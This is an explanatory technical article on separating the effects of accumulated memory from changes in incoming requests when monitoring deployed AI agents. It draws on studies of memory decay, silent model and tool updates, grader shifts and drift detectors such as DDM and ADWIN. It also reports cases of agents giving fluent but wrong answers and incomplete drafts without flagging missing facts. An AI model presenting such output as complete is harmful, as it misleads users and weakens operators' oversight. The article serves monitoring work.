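# Separating accumulation effects from input drift when monitoring deployed AI agents

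## Why a decline in a deployed agent is hard to attribute

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks such as answering email, querying databases and editing files. Many agents now keep a memory between tasks. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of 435 works, defines this class of agent as those whose behaviour depends on state from before the current task. The class includes an agent that runs once a day and reads its old notes, but not one that runs continuously and wipes everything between requests. Operators of such agents usually track a measure of quality, such as the share of tasks completed or the number of unsafe replies, and this measure may get worse over the months. The stored material could be the cause, but people may also have begun to ask for different or harder things, and the measure would worsen in the same way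 in either case.

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) show the problem on real email. They ran two agents, one with memory and one without, through the same mailbox from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed at the end of 2001. Its 1,867 messages dated from January 2000 to August 2001. A language model flagged unsafe replies, such as those that leaked private information or made commitments without authority. The running total of violations rose for both agents.

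The second agent had nothing stored, so memory cannot explain its rise. The mail itself had changed: the company was nearing collapse, volume was surging and the topics were growing more sensitive. An operator who had run only the first agent could easily have blamed its memory. (A running total can also only go up, so even a constant error rate draws a rising line.)

The gap between the two lines is more informative than the slope of either. Across several such mailboxes, the agent without memory consistently committed fewer violations than the versions with memory, on the same messages in the same order. This is some evidence that memory added violations, but it does not show that the harm grew as the memory filled. The later messages, such as those from August 2001, were also more sensitive, so a careless disclosure could reveal more. Al-Tawaha and colleagues call the comparison a realism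 check and address the causal question with fixed probes, a set of test requests that stays the same while the memory varies.

### An agent with state

How a task turns out depends on the request $X_t$, the accumulated state $M_t$, the model and its harness $A_t$, and the outside world $W_t$:

$$Y_t = f(X_t, M_t, A_t, W_t)$$

The accumulated state is everything the agent carries from earlier tasks into later ones, such as notes, summaries, retrieved records and files it has written. Ding and colleagues also count permissions, credentials and open commitments. The harness is the software around the model, including its prompts, tools and memory system. The world includes the websites, databases and people the agent deals with. Language models can answer the same request differently each time, so $Y_t$ is a draw from a distribution, and any comparison has to use averages over many runs.

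The state differs from the other three terms because the agent's own work rewrites it. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, write the step as

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, H_t; \theta)$$

where $H_t$ is the dialogue of session $t$, $U$ is the procedure that writes to memory, and $\theta$ stands for its settings, including the model that does the writing. Today's state therefore depends on every earlier request. It also depends on whichever model was writing the notes at the time, so a model update can leave traces in memory long after the update itself.

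None of this requires a change to the model's weights, the numbers that training fixes. Zhu and colleagues mention a personal planner that keeps enforcing a dietary restriction after the user has lifted it. Suppose the user asks for a Friday dinner menu three times. In January the planner proposes lasagne. In February, after she has told it that she must avoid dairy and it has saved a note, it proposes a curry without cream. By June she can eat dairy again and has mentioned this in passing, but the old note survives and the planner still leaves out the cheese. The request and the weights are the same each time, but the note improves the answer in February and makes it wrong in June. The wrong answer may also look normal. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) makes this point with a customer's old address, which leads an agent to a confidently wrong action.

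### Accumulation effect and input drift

The accumulation effect is the difference in outcomes between running an agent with its accumulated state and running it with a specified reference state, using the same requests, model and tools. The reference is usually an empty memory or the memory at launch. These differ when the operator loads a handbook or a customer list before the first task, and the choice between them can change whether the measured effect is positive or negative.

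A test in *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) shows that the same accumulated memory can count as hurting or helping an agent, depending on the reference state it is compared with. One memory system in the test keeps a curated summary within a fixed size, so old facts drop out as new ones arrive. On questions about the early part of a user's history, it scored 96% after three weeks of history and 72% after nine. The nine-week memory is 24 points worse than the three-week memory but still much better than an empty one, because the users are invented and an agent with no memory of them could do little more than guess.

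Input drift is a change over time in what people ask the agent to do. The mix of tasks may shift, as when a support agent that mostly handled password problems starts to receive billing disputes. Difficulty may also change within one kind of task, as when billing disputes become more complicated. This change is harder to spot because the ticket counts in each category stay the same.

Suppose a support agent resolves 90% of its requests in its first month and 80% in its sixth, while the model, tools, world and scoring stay constant. The logs show how the agent performed on launch requests with launch memory (90%) and on month-six requests with month-six memory (80%). They do not show how it would have performed on month-six requests with launch memory. Without that figure, we cannot tell how much of the decline came from the change in requests and how much from the accumulated memory.

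| Success on month-six requests with launch memory | Accumulation effect | Effect of input drift |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −10 points | 0 |
| 80% | 0 | −10 points |
| 70% | +10 points | −20 points |

Each row fits the logs exactly. In the last row, the work gets much harder, and only the agent's memory keeps its performance from falling further. The split applies to the month-six requests; the same memory might have a different effect on the launch requests.

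Accumulation and input drift can plausibly push an agent's performance in opposite directions. *MemGuard* (2026) follows agents through long streams of tasks without resetting their memory. The efficiency of the agent without memory varied mainly with task difficulty, while the agents with memory gradually pulled ahead in performance. If the tasks in a deployment were also getting harder, the gain from memory could cancel the loss from harder tasks, so a flat performance curve doesn't prove that nothing has changed.

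### Other causes that look the same

The example held the model, the tools and the scoring constant. Operators often cannot.

An agent's performance may decline because its model or prompts have changed. Many operators rent their model from a provider, and the model behind a given name can change. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers and found that only two publish a central list of which dated version each general name currently points to. The name "deepseek-chat", for example, has referred to several versions of the model since it became available in May 2024. Providers can also change system prompts, routing or retrieval without changing the weights. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 model endpoints over more than four months, which found 37 suspected changes at seven providers. These changes were inferred from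 shifts in the models' output probabilities, with no ground truth to check them against, but they suggest that operators should not assume their model stays the same.

Changes to the operator's own harness can degrade an agent just as much. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons (March 4), a bug in clearing old reasoning (March 26), and a prompt instruction that limited reply length (April 16). Each affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and from then on it deleted earlier reasoning at every turn. Users saw forgetfulness and repetition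 in older sessions. A decaying memory would produce the same symptoms, but this fault was in the code and did not involve the stored notes.

The change was visible in session logs. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the agent had shifted from researching first towards editing first (InfoQ, 2026). The symptoms she found closely match Anthropic's account, but identifying the causes still required Anthropic's own record of what it had shipped and when. The bug alone took over a week to find and confirm.

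A deployed agent's performance can decline because its tools change. Agents often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced the version histories of 515 MCP servers and found that 54.6% of the original tools had changed or gone out of use by the latest version. In simulations of such changes, task success fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some changes raise no error. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) documents one in GitHub's server, where a call that creates a code repository from a name alone makes the repository public in version 1.3 and private in version 1.4. An agent with a note in memory that this call "works" would keep making it after the update, and the resulting failure would be due partly to the tool and partly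 to the memory.

When another language model grades the agent's work, updating that grader can change the agent's scores even if the agent hasn't changed. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three graders score the same research proposals. Updating one grader, Mistral-Small, changed 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, and the new version gave 93% of all proposals the same score. Two of the three updates raised the average score, so a new grader may hide a real decline as easily as create a false one.

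A grader can mislead even if it is never updated. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that a fixed judge can agree less with people when the cases it grades change, so input drift can make the grades less accurate as well as the agent's work worse. A grader's error rate may also differ between agents with and without memory. A human annotator checked the judge that Al-Tawaha and colleagues used and found that it had wrongly flagged 112 of 678 safe replies from agents with memory (17%), compared with 35 of 772 from agents without (5%). The Enron part of that check had only two false alarms in 186 pairs, but the pooled figures show how grading errors can be mistaken for an accumulation effect.

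### What depends on the answer

Clearing the memory is the right response to a harmful accumulation effect. In the last row of the table above, it would be a mistake, because the agent would lose records that were helping it and success would drop from 80% to 70%. Retraining or a stronger model suits requests that exceed what the present model can do. It helps less when the right fact never reaches the model. Zhu and colleagues found that a better reading model helped far less when the memory system simply retrieved old passages than when the model had the full history. If the agent has drifted into work it was never suited to, the operator can restrict its tasks. Sometimes it is best to leave the agent alone, for instance after a month of hard requests on which any agent would have scored lower, or after a grader has become stricter.

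*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes how a team that misjudges whether its grader has changed may roll back a healthy product, or let a real regression through because it mistakes the alarm for a grading fault. Even a team that correctly traces a decline to the agent's memory still has to find out whether the agent failed to store a fact, failed to retrieve it, or misused it once retrieved, because each failure needs a different repair.

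Practitioners are mostly still struggling to detect a decline, which is the step before attributing it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, held three workshops in 2025 with more than 200 participants and reviewed 87 papers. The resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), lists detecting degradation and drift as an open barrier. One participant asked, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" Correct answers to compare against are often late, expensive or missing. Participants also said it is unclear what to do after a monitor finds an anomaly, which is the stage at which attribution would take place. None of the obstacles the report lists for checking whether a system still works concerns telling one cause of a decline from another.

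One of those obstacles does bear directly on attribution. Participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines. For an agent with memory, a baseline needs a score from the first month, a memory snapshot (a saved copy of the accumulated state that the operator can reload for testing), and a record of the model version, prompts and tools in use at the time. An operator who saved no snapshot at launch can still compare today's agent with an empty one, but cannot run today's requests against the memory the agent started with.

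## What accumulated memory does when the tasks stay the same

Unlike that operator, researchers in a laboratory can isolate the accumulation effect by saving an agent's memory at every stage and putting the same requests to each saved copy with all else fixed. How this effect develops over time matters because every method for separating it from input drift has to make some assumption about it. The simplest assumption is that the effect changes at a steady rate, but few of the experiments show this.

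### Lessons that a model keeps rewriting

Many agents save short lessons from past tasks instead of full records. After a task, a language model condenses the record into a lesson and merges it with earlier ones, a step called consolidation. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested repeated consolidation in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, the memory's usefulness peaked near step 20 and declined through step 100, sometimes leaving the agent with a lower score than it had without memory. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the success rate fell from 64% with lessons from 8 examples to 20% with lessons from 128, the same rate as without memory.

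Zhang and colleagues used a language model as a judge, and it labelled some of the ScienceWorld memory entries as garbage, including the advice that focusing on the wrong substance does not help to change the right one. In one series of 20 rewriting rounds, the average test score fell from 7.45 after the first round to −7.68 after the tenth and −8.66 after the twentieth. The memory had 16, 10 and 17 entries at those points, so it got worse without growing much.

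Their best-replicated measurement uses ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver has to infer the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. GPT-5.4 worked through the puzzles repeatedly, and each pass is called an epoch. The correct solutions were available at every memory update. The researchers ran the whole procedure ten times.

| Memory | Mean accuracy (± standard deviation) | Puzzles solved in at least one of ten runs |
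|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% (± 5.4) | 33 of 33 |
| After 1 epoch | 55.1% (± 4.9) | 22 of 33 |
| After 10 epochs | 38.5% (± 5.3) | 20 of 33 |

The 20-point fall is far larger than the variation between runs. The score in the top row is somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved at least half the time without memory, and a puzzle can pass that test partly by luck. This does not bias the comparison between the two lower rows, which still differ by almost 17 points.

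After one epoch (the middle row), the mean had hardly moved, yet the agent failed 11 puzzles in all ten runs. For the mean to stay at 55%, the agent must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. Memory had made it more reliable on some puzzles and caused it to fail others consistently, a change the mean didn't show.

The paper's headline result, on 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved without memory, is less solid. The paper gives the later failure rate as 54% in one place and 46% in another. The starting success rate of 100% is also doubtful. If GPT-5.4 had solved those 19 every time and the other 14 at least half the time, its no-memory mean on all 33 would have been at least about 79%, not 58.5%.

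An agent sometimes fails a task it has solved before, even when nothing has changed. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by rerunning an agent without memory on tasks it had solved in most of three earlier attempts. The agent failed 9.7% of them. To show that memory broke previously solved tasks, the failure rate with memory has to be higher than this, and for several existing memory methods it was not clearly higher. Memory did appear to cause some failures. Lee and colleagues collected 355 cases in which an agent failed with memory after solving the task three times out of three without it, and a language model judge traced 52% of them to a stored item that the agent had followed. Average scores still rose with every memory method they tried.

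A better agent that manages its own notes might avoid the decline. Zhang and colleagues gave four models full control over their memory in a general coding agent and tested each on 50 puzzles during the run.

| Model | No memory | Peak (step) | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% (32) | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% (64) | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% (64) | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% (128) | 18% |

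All four models' scores rise and then fall, but they differ in ways an operator would care about. Claude Sonnet 5 ends 8 points above its score with no memory, while GPT-5.5 gains almost nothing and ends 10 points below its own. Each puzzle is worth 2 points, and the sampling error on a single score is about 6 or 7 points. Measuring from the peak also exaggerates the decline a little, since the highest of several noisy scores is usually a lucky one. The 22-point swings of GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are hard to explain by noise, but GPT-5.5's peak is only one puzzle above its baseline and may be noise.

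### The same experience, stored differently

The decline depends heavily on how the agent writes its memory. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 consolidate the same 19 puzzles either in one pass or one puzzle at a time. Over ten runs, accuracy averaged 70.0% with the one-pass memory and 55.8% with the puzzle-by-puzzle memory. This 14-point gap is much smaller than the gap of more than 40 points in a single run that the paper plots. Since both memories drew on the same puzzles, the extra loss came from the repeated rewriting.

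A second control skips consolidation and keeps the raw record of each solved puzzle. On unseen puzzles of the same kinds, GPT-5.4 scored 38.6% without memory and 76.6% with the raw records, and the score did not decline as the records accumulated. With lessons that it rewrote after every puzzle, it scored 43.2% at step 400. That rose to 64.0% when the model could delete old lessons but not edit them. Padding the prompt with other puzzles to about 790,000 tokens lowered the score by less than 4 points, so prompt length does not explain the low score with rewritten lessons.

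In this work, the number of rewrites is a better guide to the harm than the amount of text. Ding and colleagues, in their survey, read the same work as showing that the harm grows with how much the agent has written and does not come from any single bad entry. The controls fit that reading poorly, because the raw store grew without harm and, in WebShop, removing one stored workflow raised the success rate. That workflow kept sending the agent to the next page when it should have bought the item.

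Searching the raw records is also a harder baseline to beat than an empty memory. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian et al., 2026) tested eleven dedicated memory systems on questions about long conversation histories. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 17.6% with no history, between 63% and 84% with the memory systems, and 90% with a plain two-round search of the raw conversations. Each system still answered some questions that the search missed, so individual results differed in both directions, as in the puzzle experiment.

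Not every memory peaks early and then decays. When the model in the puzzle experiment consolidated 32 puzzles at a time, it scored 56%, 50% and 59% at steps 100, 200 and 400, with no clear trend. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) updated several memory designs ten times and tested each version on the same held-out tasks, with the memory frozen during the test. Llama-4-Scout declined in the later rounds when it stored both records and lessons, especially on ScienceWorld. Qwen3-Coder-Next, which stored only lessons, fluctuated on WebShop. Keeping lessons for reuse lowered scores by 3 to 28 points compared with discarding them after each task, but Wang and colleagues state that their analysis does not imply that long-run decline is inevitable.

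Memory can also become more useful over time, as with the widening lead in *MemGuard*, although its curves are cumulative averages, which would be slow to show a late decline. In *LiveMACE* (2026), which follows agents through changing markets, Gemini earned lower returns with memory than without it over the full period, but higher returns in the late phase. An operator who evaluated that memory early would have switched it off before it became useful.

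### Four ways of losing a fact

Besides lessons, an assistant has to remember facts about its user. Zhu and colleagues built a benchmark, AgingBench, to track what happens to those facts. A simulated user talks to the assistant over 50 sessions, and the facts appear in the first eight. The assistant answers the same questions about them at ten checkpoints, and a rule-based scorer compares its answers with a key. AgingBench distinguishes four mechanisms, each with its own measure.

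Compression is the loss of facts when a system condenses or rewrites its memory. The compression score is the share of facts missing from memory at session 50. For example, a user mentioned in session 4 that they were loyal to a cosmetics brand called VelvetEssence. One system rewrote its entire memory as a summary after every session, within a word limit. As the summary grew, the line about the brand moved from 40% of the way through the text to 93%, and between sessions 30 and 35 the limit cut it off.

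Interference occurs when a fact is still in memory but similar facts make it harder for the agent to recall. For example, a user gives a library card number, and later conversations mention an uncle's and a cousin's numbers. AgingBench scores interference as the drop in accuracy from session 8 to session 50, counting at each point only the facts whose correct value is still in memory.

Revision failures concern facts that change. For example, a user moves to a new coworking space, and the assistant names an old one. The score is the share of changed facts for which the assistant, at session 50, gives a version other than the current one. Questions about facts that never changed, such as the name of a nutritionist, serve as controls.

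Maintenance covers what the operator does to the memory. At session 30, the researchers replaced the model that writes the memory and left the model that answers questions unchanged. They also continued a second run without the replacement. The score is the additional share of stored facts lost by session 50 in the run with the replacement, compared with the second run. This is the mixed case from the previous section, in which a model update affects the agent through its notes.

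The table gives the losses Zhu and colleagues measured for six of their ten systems. GPT-6 Luna both wrote and read the memory until the replacement. Zero is best, and a negative value means the replacement saved facts.

| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG (searches the raw conversations) | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| MemoryOS (stores pages, topic summaries and a user profile) | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
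| SimpleMem (extracts short items) | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Self-managed (the model edits a notebook) | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Summarize (rewrites one summary) | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Consolidating (latest session in full, the rest as a summary) | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

Systems that keep everything lose no facts but often return an outdated one. A system that consolidates its memory nearly always returns the current value of a fact that changed, but by session 50 it has lost 97% of the facts that stayed the same. Its interference score means little because it is based on only about four surviving facts across all the test histories.

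When the model writes the memory itself, the choice of model matters as much as the memory design. The self-managed notebook lost 9% of its facts with GPT-6 Luna and 76% with the older GPT-4o mini. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-6 Luna at session 30 saved some facts (a maintenance score of −0.21). But newer models don't always preserve more facts. When another model took over the Consolidating memory that Claude Haiku 4.5 had built, an additional 64% of the stored facts were lost.

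Some of these losses are sudden. One notebook that GPT-4o mini maintained lost 86 notes in a single update after session 24, leaving five. Naive RAG named the current value of a changed fact 96% of the time when there had been 10 versions, but only 53% with 20 and 32% with 30. Its search returns a limited number of passages, so once the versions outnumber them, the current one may not be among the results.

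### Why interference leaves no visible signal

Naive RAG stores every conversation word for word, and the facts in this part of the test never change. Even so, its accuracy with GPT-6 Luna as the reader fell from 99% at session 8 to 62% at session 50. The same model still scored 94% when given the entire history at once, so it could use the evidence when its input included it.

Zhu and colleagues trace in detail how one case produces the wrong answer. The user's budget app works with ZephyrBank. Much later, the user discusses an app belonging to someone called Alex, which works with StarlingBank. When asked about the user's own bank connection, the system searches for passages that resemble the question. It retrieves both bank names, but the sentence naming StarlingBank has only "it" as its subject, and the search misses the passages that identify the app as Alex's. That sentence seems to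 fit the question, so the model answers StarlingBank. Six of the seven memory systems in this comparison gave that answer, though not all for the same reason. AgingBench includes a procedure for finding out whether storage, search or reading failed.

None of these steps produces an error message. The search succeeds, the model has no sign that a passage is missing, and the reply is as fluent as a correct one. As the histories grew, the model seldom said that it did not know and increasingly gave someone else's value. The test prompt asked for a bare name or number, which discourages admissions of ignorance, so the model may admit ignorance more often in ordinary use. But when the researchers replaced questions with errands, such as drafting an email to "my current nutritionist", accuracy fell further. Most of the failed drafts looked complete, and only a minority asked the user for the missing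 detail.

In the tests reported in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents that had the right fact in their context still failed to act on it about half the time (45% to 53%, depending on the memory system). A monitor that counts refusals, crashes or failed tool calls would miss most of these errors, and one that checks whether the fact is still in storage would miss them too. Detecting them requires comparing the agent's answers with the correct ones.

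### Subtracting the mere presence of memory

Stored memories give an agent particular content to read, and they also lengthen its prompt, whatever their content. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) separate these two effects in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*. They use "tool-drift" to mean that a stored personal preference affects the settings the agent chooses for an unrelated professional task. This is unrelated to input drift. In one scenario, the memory records that a user likes to skim novels, and the agent then selects "quick" over "comprehensive" validation before merging a large product catalogue.

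The researchers ran each of 105 scenarios with no memory, with neutral memories, and with memories that express a bias such as impatience or thrift. The neutral memories match the biased ones in format, length and detail. For each memory condition $c$, the degradation rate is

$$r_c = \frac{|D_c|}{|P^*|}$$

where $P^*$ is the set of settings that matter for the task and $D_c$ is the subset that moved from its no-memory value to a worse one. The drift is the difference between the biased and neutral rates, $\Delta = r_b - r_n$. Random variation between runs also moves some settings, and the subtraction removes this along with the effect of extra text.

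Across eight models, the share of important settings that got worse was 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories and 0.38 to 0.83 with biased ones, a drift of 0.33 to 0.78. For GPT-5.4, the shares were about 0.07 and 0.50. Nearly all of the harm came from the content of the memories. Quantity again mattered little, since a small share of biased entries among neutral ones could bring the drift close to its maximum.

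Dabas and colleagues designed these scenarios as a worst case. An automated loop revised each one over four attempts to make GPT-5.2 drift as far as possible, so the rates measure how susceptible models are, not how often they drift in practice. The memories also contained words from the tools' settings. When the researchers swapped in biased memories from other scenarios that shared no wording with the settings, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85% of its drift, but GPT-5.4 kept only 41%.

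The same subtraction applies to deployed agents. If an operator compares a full memory with an empty one, the difference includes the effect that any text of that length would have. A neutral memory of the same length is an easy control to add, and with it the operator can tell whether to look for bad entries or just shorten the prompt.

### What a monitoring method can assume

A linear trend with agent age is a poor default model of how accumulated memory affects performance. GLM 5.2 scored 22% both with no memory and at step 400, so comparing only those two points gives an accumulation effect of zero, the same result as if memory had never mattered. But clearing the memory at step 64 would have lowered the score by 22 points, while doing so at step 400 would have made no difference.

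Non-monotone effects can also lead operators to attribute changes in performance to the wrong cause. Suppose, using Claude Sonnet 5's figures, that the requests became harder up to step 64, enough to lower performance by 18 points, and then stayed at that difficulty. If the two effects add, the harder requests cancel the gain from accumulated memory, and logged performance stays at 40% until step 64. It then falls to 30% by step 400, while the requests are no longer changing. An operator looking for the cause of the fall will correctly find nothing new in the traffic, and may wrongly conclude that the traffic never changed.

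The experiments suggest testing an agent at several ages and recording the number of memory updates as well as the date. The count matters because rewriting causes much of the decline in the puzzle experiments, and a busy agent may rewrite its notes more often in a week than a quiet one does in a year. Keeping results for individual tasks also helps, since an average can stay the same while many tasks improve and many others get worse. The size and even the direction of the effect vary with the memory design and the model that writes the memory, so an operator cannot rely on a decay rate from another system's benchmark.

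These tests differ from real deployments in ways that both inflate and reduce the measured losses. AgingBench packs the distracting material of 200 sessions into 50, which speeds up the losses, but its direct questions are easier than real tasks. Its conversations are synthetic, and Zhu and colleagues leave validation against production data to future work. The puzzle experiments force an update after every puzzle or small batch and return to the same few families of problem, whereas a support agent may never see the same ticket twice. That variety can hide harm without preventing it. Ding and colleagues cite a benchmark in which the damage from memory stayed hidden in ordinary task streams and appeared only when the researchers controlled how often tasks could reuse earlier experience.

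## Detecting a change in the requests or in the error rate

Most operators cannot rerun the same tasks at every stage of an agent's life, as was done in those experiments. They have a log of requests and outcomes, and standard statistical tools can raise an alarm when the requests change or the agent starts to fail more often. Both alarms take little compute, but neither measures an accumulation effect. How much an operator can learn from them about the cause depends on what else the operator has recorded.

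### What to record with each request

| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Full request and date | Comparing current requests with those at launch |
| Kind of task | Tracking the task mix and the error rate within each kind |
| Memory snapshot identifier | Reloading the state the agent had when it failed |
| Memory size and number of updates so far | Spotting sudden losses and heavy rewriting |
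| Versions of the model and prompts | Matching an alarm to a change in the model or harness |
| Versions and settings of the tools | Matching an alarm to a change in a tool |
| Outcome and version of the scorer | Checking whether the grading changed |

Saving a full copy of the memory for every request would usually take too much space. The operator can instead save a weekly snapshot and log every write in between, which is enough to rebuild the memory as it was at any request. Recording only the memory's size takes even less space. This would have revealed the notebook's sudden loss of 86 notes, but not the decline of the ScienceWorld lessons.

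A tool's version number alone is not enough to detect every change that matters to an agent. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) lists eight kinds of change that can break an agent's stored skills, including new web addresses, authentication rules and data formats. If a model provider does not disclose its versions, the operator can send the same prompts at intervals and compare the replies. *You've Changed* (2025) compares simple features of the text, such as how positive it sounds, and can detect an altered system prompt as well as a different model.

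### Covariate shift and concept drift

Write $X$ for a request and $Y$ for its outcome. Their joint distribution has two factors:

$$P(X, Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$$

In a covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same, as when a support agent receives more billing disputes but resolves each type of dispute as often as before. In concept drift, $P(Y \mid X)$ changes, as when the agent resolves the same disputes less often.

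Whether a change counts as input drift depends on how much of the request $X$ captures. Suppose billing disputes become more complicated. This is a change in the inputs if $X$ is the full text, but if $X$ is only the label "billing", the inputs look the same and the lower success rate looks like concept drift. An operator who logs only task categories will misread some input drift as a change in the agent or the world.

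Some shifts do not hurt the model's performance. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (Panda, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) calls these shifts benign and notes that they tend to cause many false positives in detectors that look only at inputs.

### Comparing two sets of requests

To test for a change in the requests, the operator first runs each one through an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that similar texts lie close together. The operator then uses a two-sample test to check whether the launch requests and the current requests could have come from the same distribution. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared several ways of detecting shifts in data and got the best results from two-sample tests on representations from a pre-trained model.

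One such test counts nearest neighbours. Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, designed theirs to detect machine-written text and hallucinations, but it suits any comparison against a fixed reference sample. Pool $n_1$ launch requests with the current ones to get $n$ in total, and find the $k$ nearest neighbours of each launch request. The test statistic is

$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{n_1} \sum_{r=1}^{k} A(N_r(x_i))$$

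where $N_r(x_i)$ is the $r$-th nearest neighbour of launch request $x_i$, and $A$ is 1 if that neighbour is also a launch request and 0 otherwise. If nothing has changed, the two sets are thoroughly mixed and the expected count is

$$E[T] = k\,\frac{n_1(n_1 - 1)}{n - 1}$$

With 500 requests from each period and $k = 1$, this comes to about 250. Suppose the operator finds 300. To judge whether that is unusual, they shuffle the labels "launch" and "current" at random, recount, and repeat a thousand times. The share of shuffles that reach 300 is the p-value. Counts in a test of this size typically vary by 10 to 20 between shuffles, so chance alone would rarely produce 300.

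Shuffling individual requests assumes they are independent. One customer who sends forty similar messages in a day can make a month look different. Shuffling each customer's requests as a group avoids this.

The operator of a busy service should expect this alarm to go off eventually. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied English prompts that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They used MAUVE, a similarity score that equals 1 when two sets of text have the same distribution. Random samples of the prompts scored 0.96 against each other, while samples from different periods averaged 0.54, and the gap widened with time. In the examples they read, later prompts were longer and had more explicit formatting instructions.

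The size of a shift does not reliably predict its harm. Seegmiller and Preum compared small models fine-tuned on prompts from a different setting than the test (mismatched models) with models fine-tuned on prompts from the test setting. The mismatched model lost 44% of the comparisons and won 37% across time periods, where similarity was 0.54. It lost 87% and won 2% across groups of users, even though similarity was higher, at 0.61. Part of this contrast comes from the study design, because the two models in each time comparison were trained on data from overlapping months. Even so, a similarity score of about 0.6 could accompany a small or a very large loss.

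### Watching the error rate

In 2004, Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which is still in common use. After $i$ requests, let $p_i$ be the share that have failed so far. Its standard deviation is

$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{p_i(1 - p_i)}{i}}$$

DDM stores $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$, the values of $p_i$ and $s_i$ when their sum was lowest. It gives a warning when $p_i + s_i \ge p_{\min} + 2s_{\min}$ and signals drift when $p_i + s_i \ge p_{\min} + 3s_{\min}$.

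Suppose the support agent has failed on 10% of its first 1,000 requests, with the minimum at the end of that period. If its error rate then doubles to 20%, the warning comes after about 105 further requests and the drift signal after about 240. If it had served 10,000 requests before the change, the drift signal would come after about 640, because $p_i$ averages over the agent's whole history. DDM therefore reacts more slowly the longer an agent has run before the error rate changes.

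ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, avoids this by discarding old data. It keeps a window $W$ of recent outcomes and, after each new one, compares the error rates in an older part and a newer part of the window. If they differ by more than a threshold $\epsilon$, it signals drift and drops the older part. The basic threshold, as the review *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives it, is

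$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m} \ln \frac{4|W|}{\delta}}, \qquad \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{old}}} + \frac{1}{n_{\text{new}}}$$

where $\delta$ sets the tolerance for false alarms. (The review describes $m$ as the harmonic mean of the two lengths, but the bound requires half of that, as written here.)

With two halves of 500 requests and $\delta = 0.05$, $m = 250$, $\ln(4 \times 1000 / 0.05) \approx 11.3$, and $\epsilon = \sqrt{11.3/500} \approx 0.15$. The error rate has to move by about 15 percentage points before ADWIN raises an alarm, so it would miss the support agent's rise from 10% to 20%, which would take about 1,220 requests in each half to detect. In a single ordinary comparison of two halves of 500, the same rise would be more than four standard errors. The basic bound is cautious because it makes no assumption about the variance and allows for many possible splits. Common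 implementations use a tighter version, but a low-traffic agent's error rate can still rise by several percentage points without an alarm.

### Why an error alarm does not identify the cause

The error rate at time $t$ averages over whatever requests arrive:

$$e_t = \sum_x p_t(x)\, P(\text{failure} \mid x, M_t, A_t, W_t)$$

Here $p_t(x)$ is the share of requests of type $x$. As before, $M_t$ is the accumulated state, $A_t$ is the model with its harness, and $W_t$ is the outside world. DDM and ADWIN receive only the successes and failures that $e_t$ generates. A rise in $e_t$ can come from any of the four terms or from the scorer.

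DDM relies on Gama and colleagues' assumption that a learner's error falls while the distribution of examples stays the same, so that a significant rise points to a change in the distribution. An agent with memory can violate this assumption because its error can rise even when the distribution hasn't changed. DDM would have signalled drift as GPT-5.4's accuracy fell in the puzzle experiments, although the puzzles never changed.

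The opposite case produces the same alarm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes an experiment in which a monitored question-answering model received harder prompts from step 200 onward and could not answer them correctly. The monitor correctly raised an alarm, although the model had not changed.

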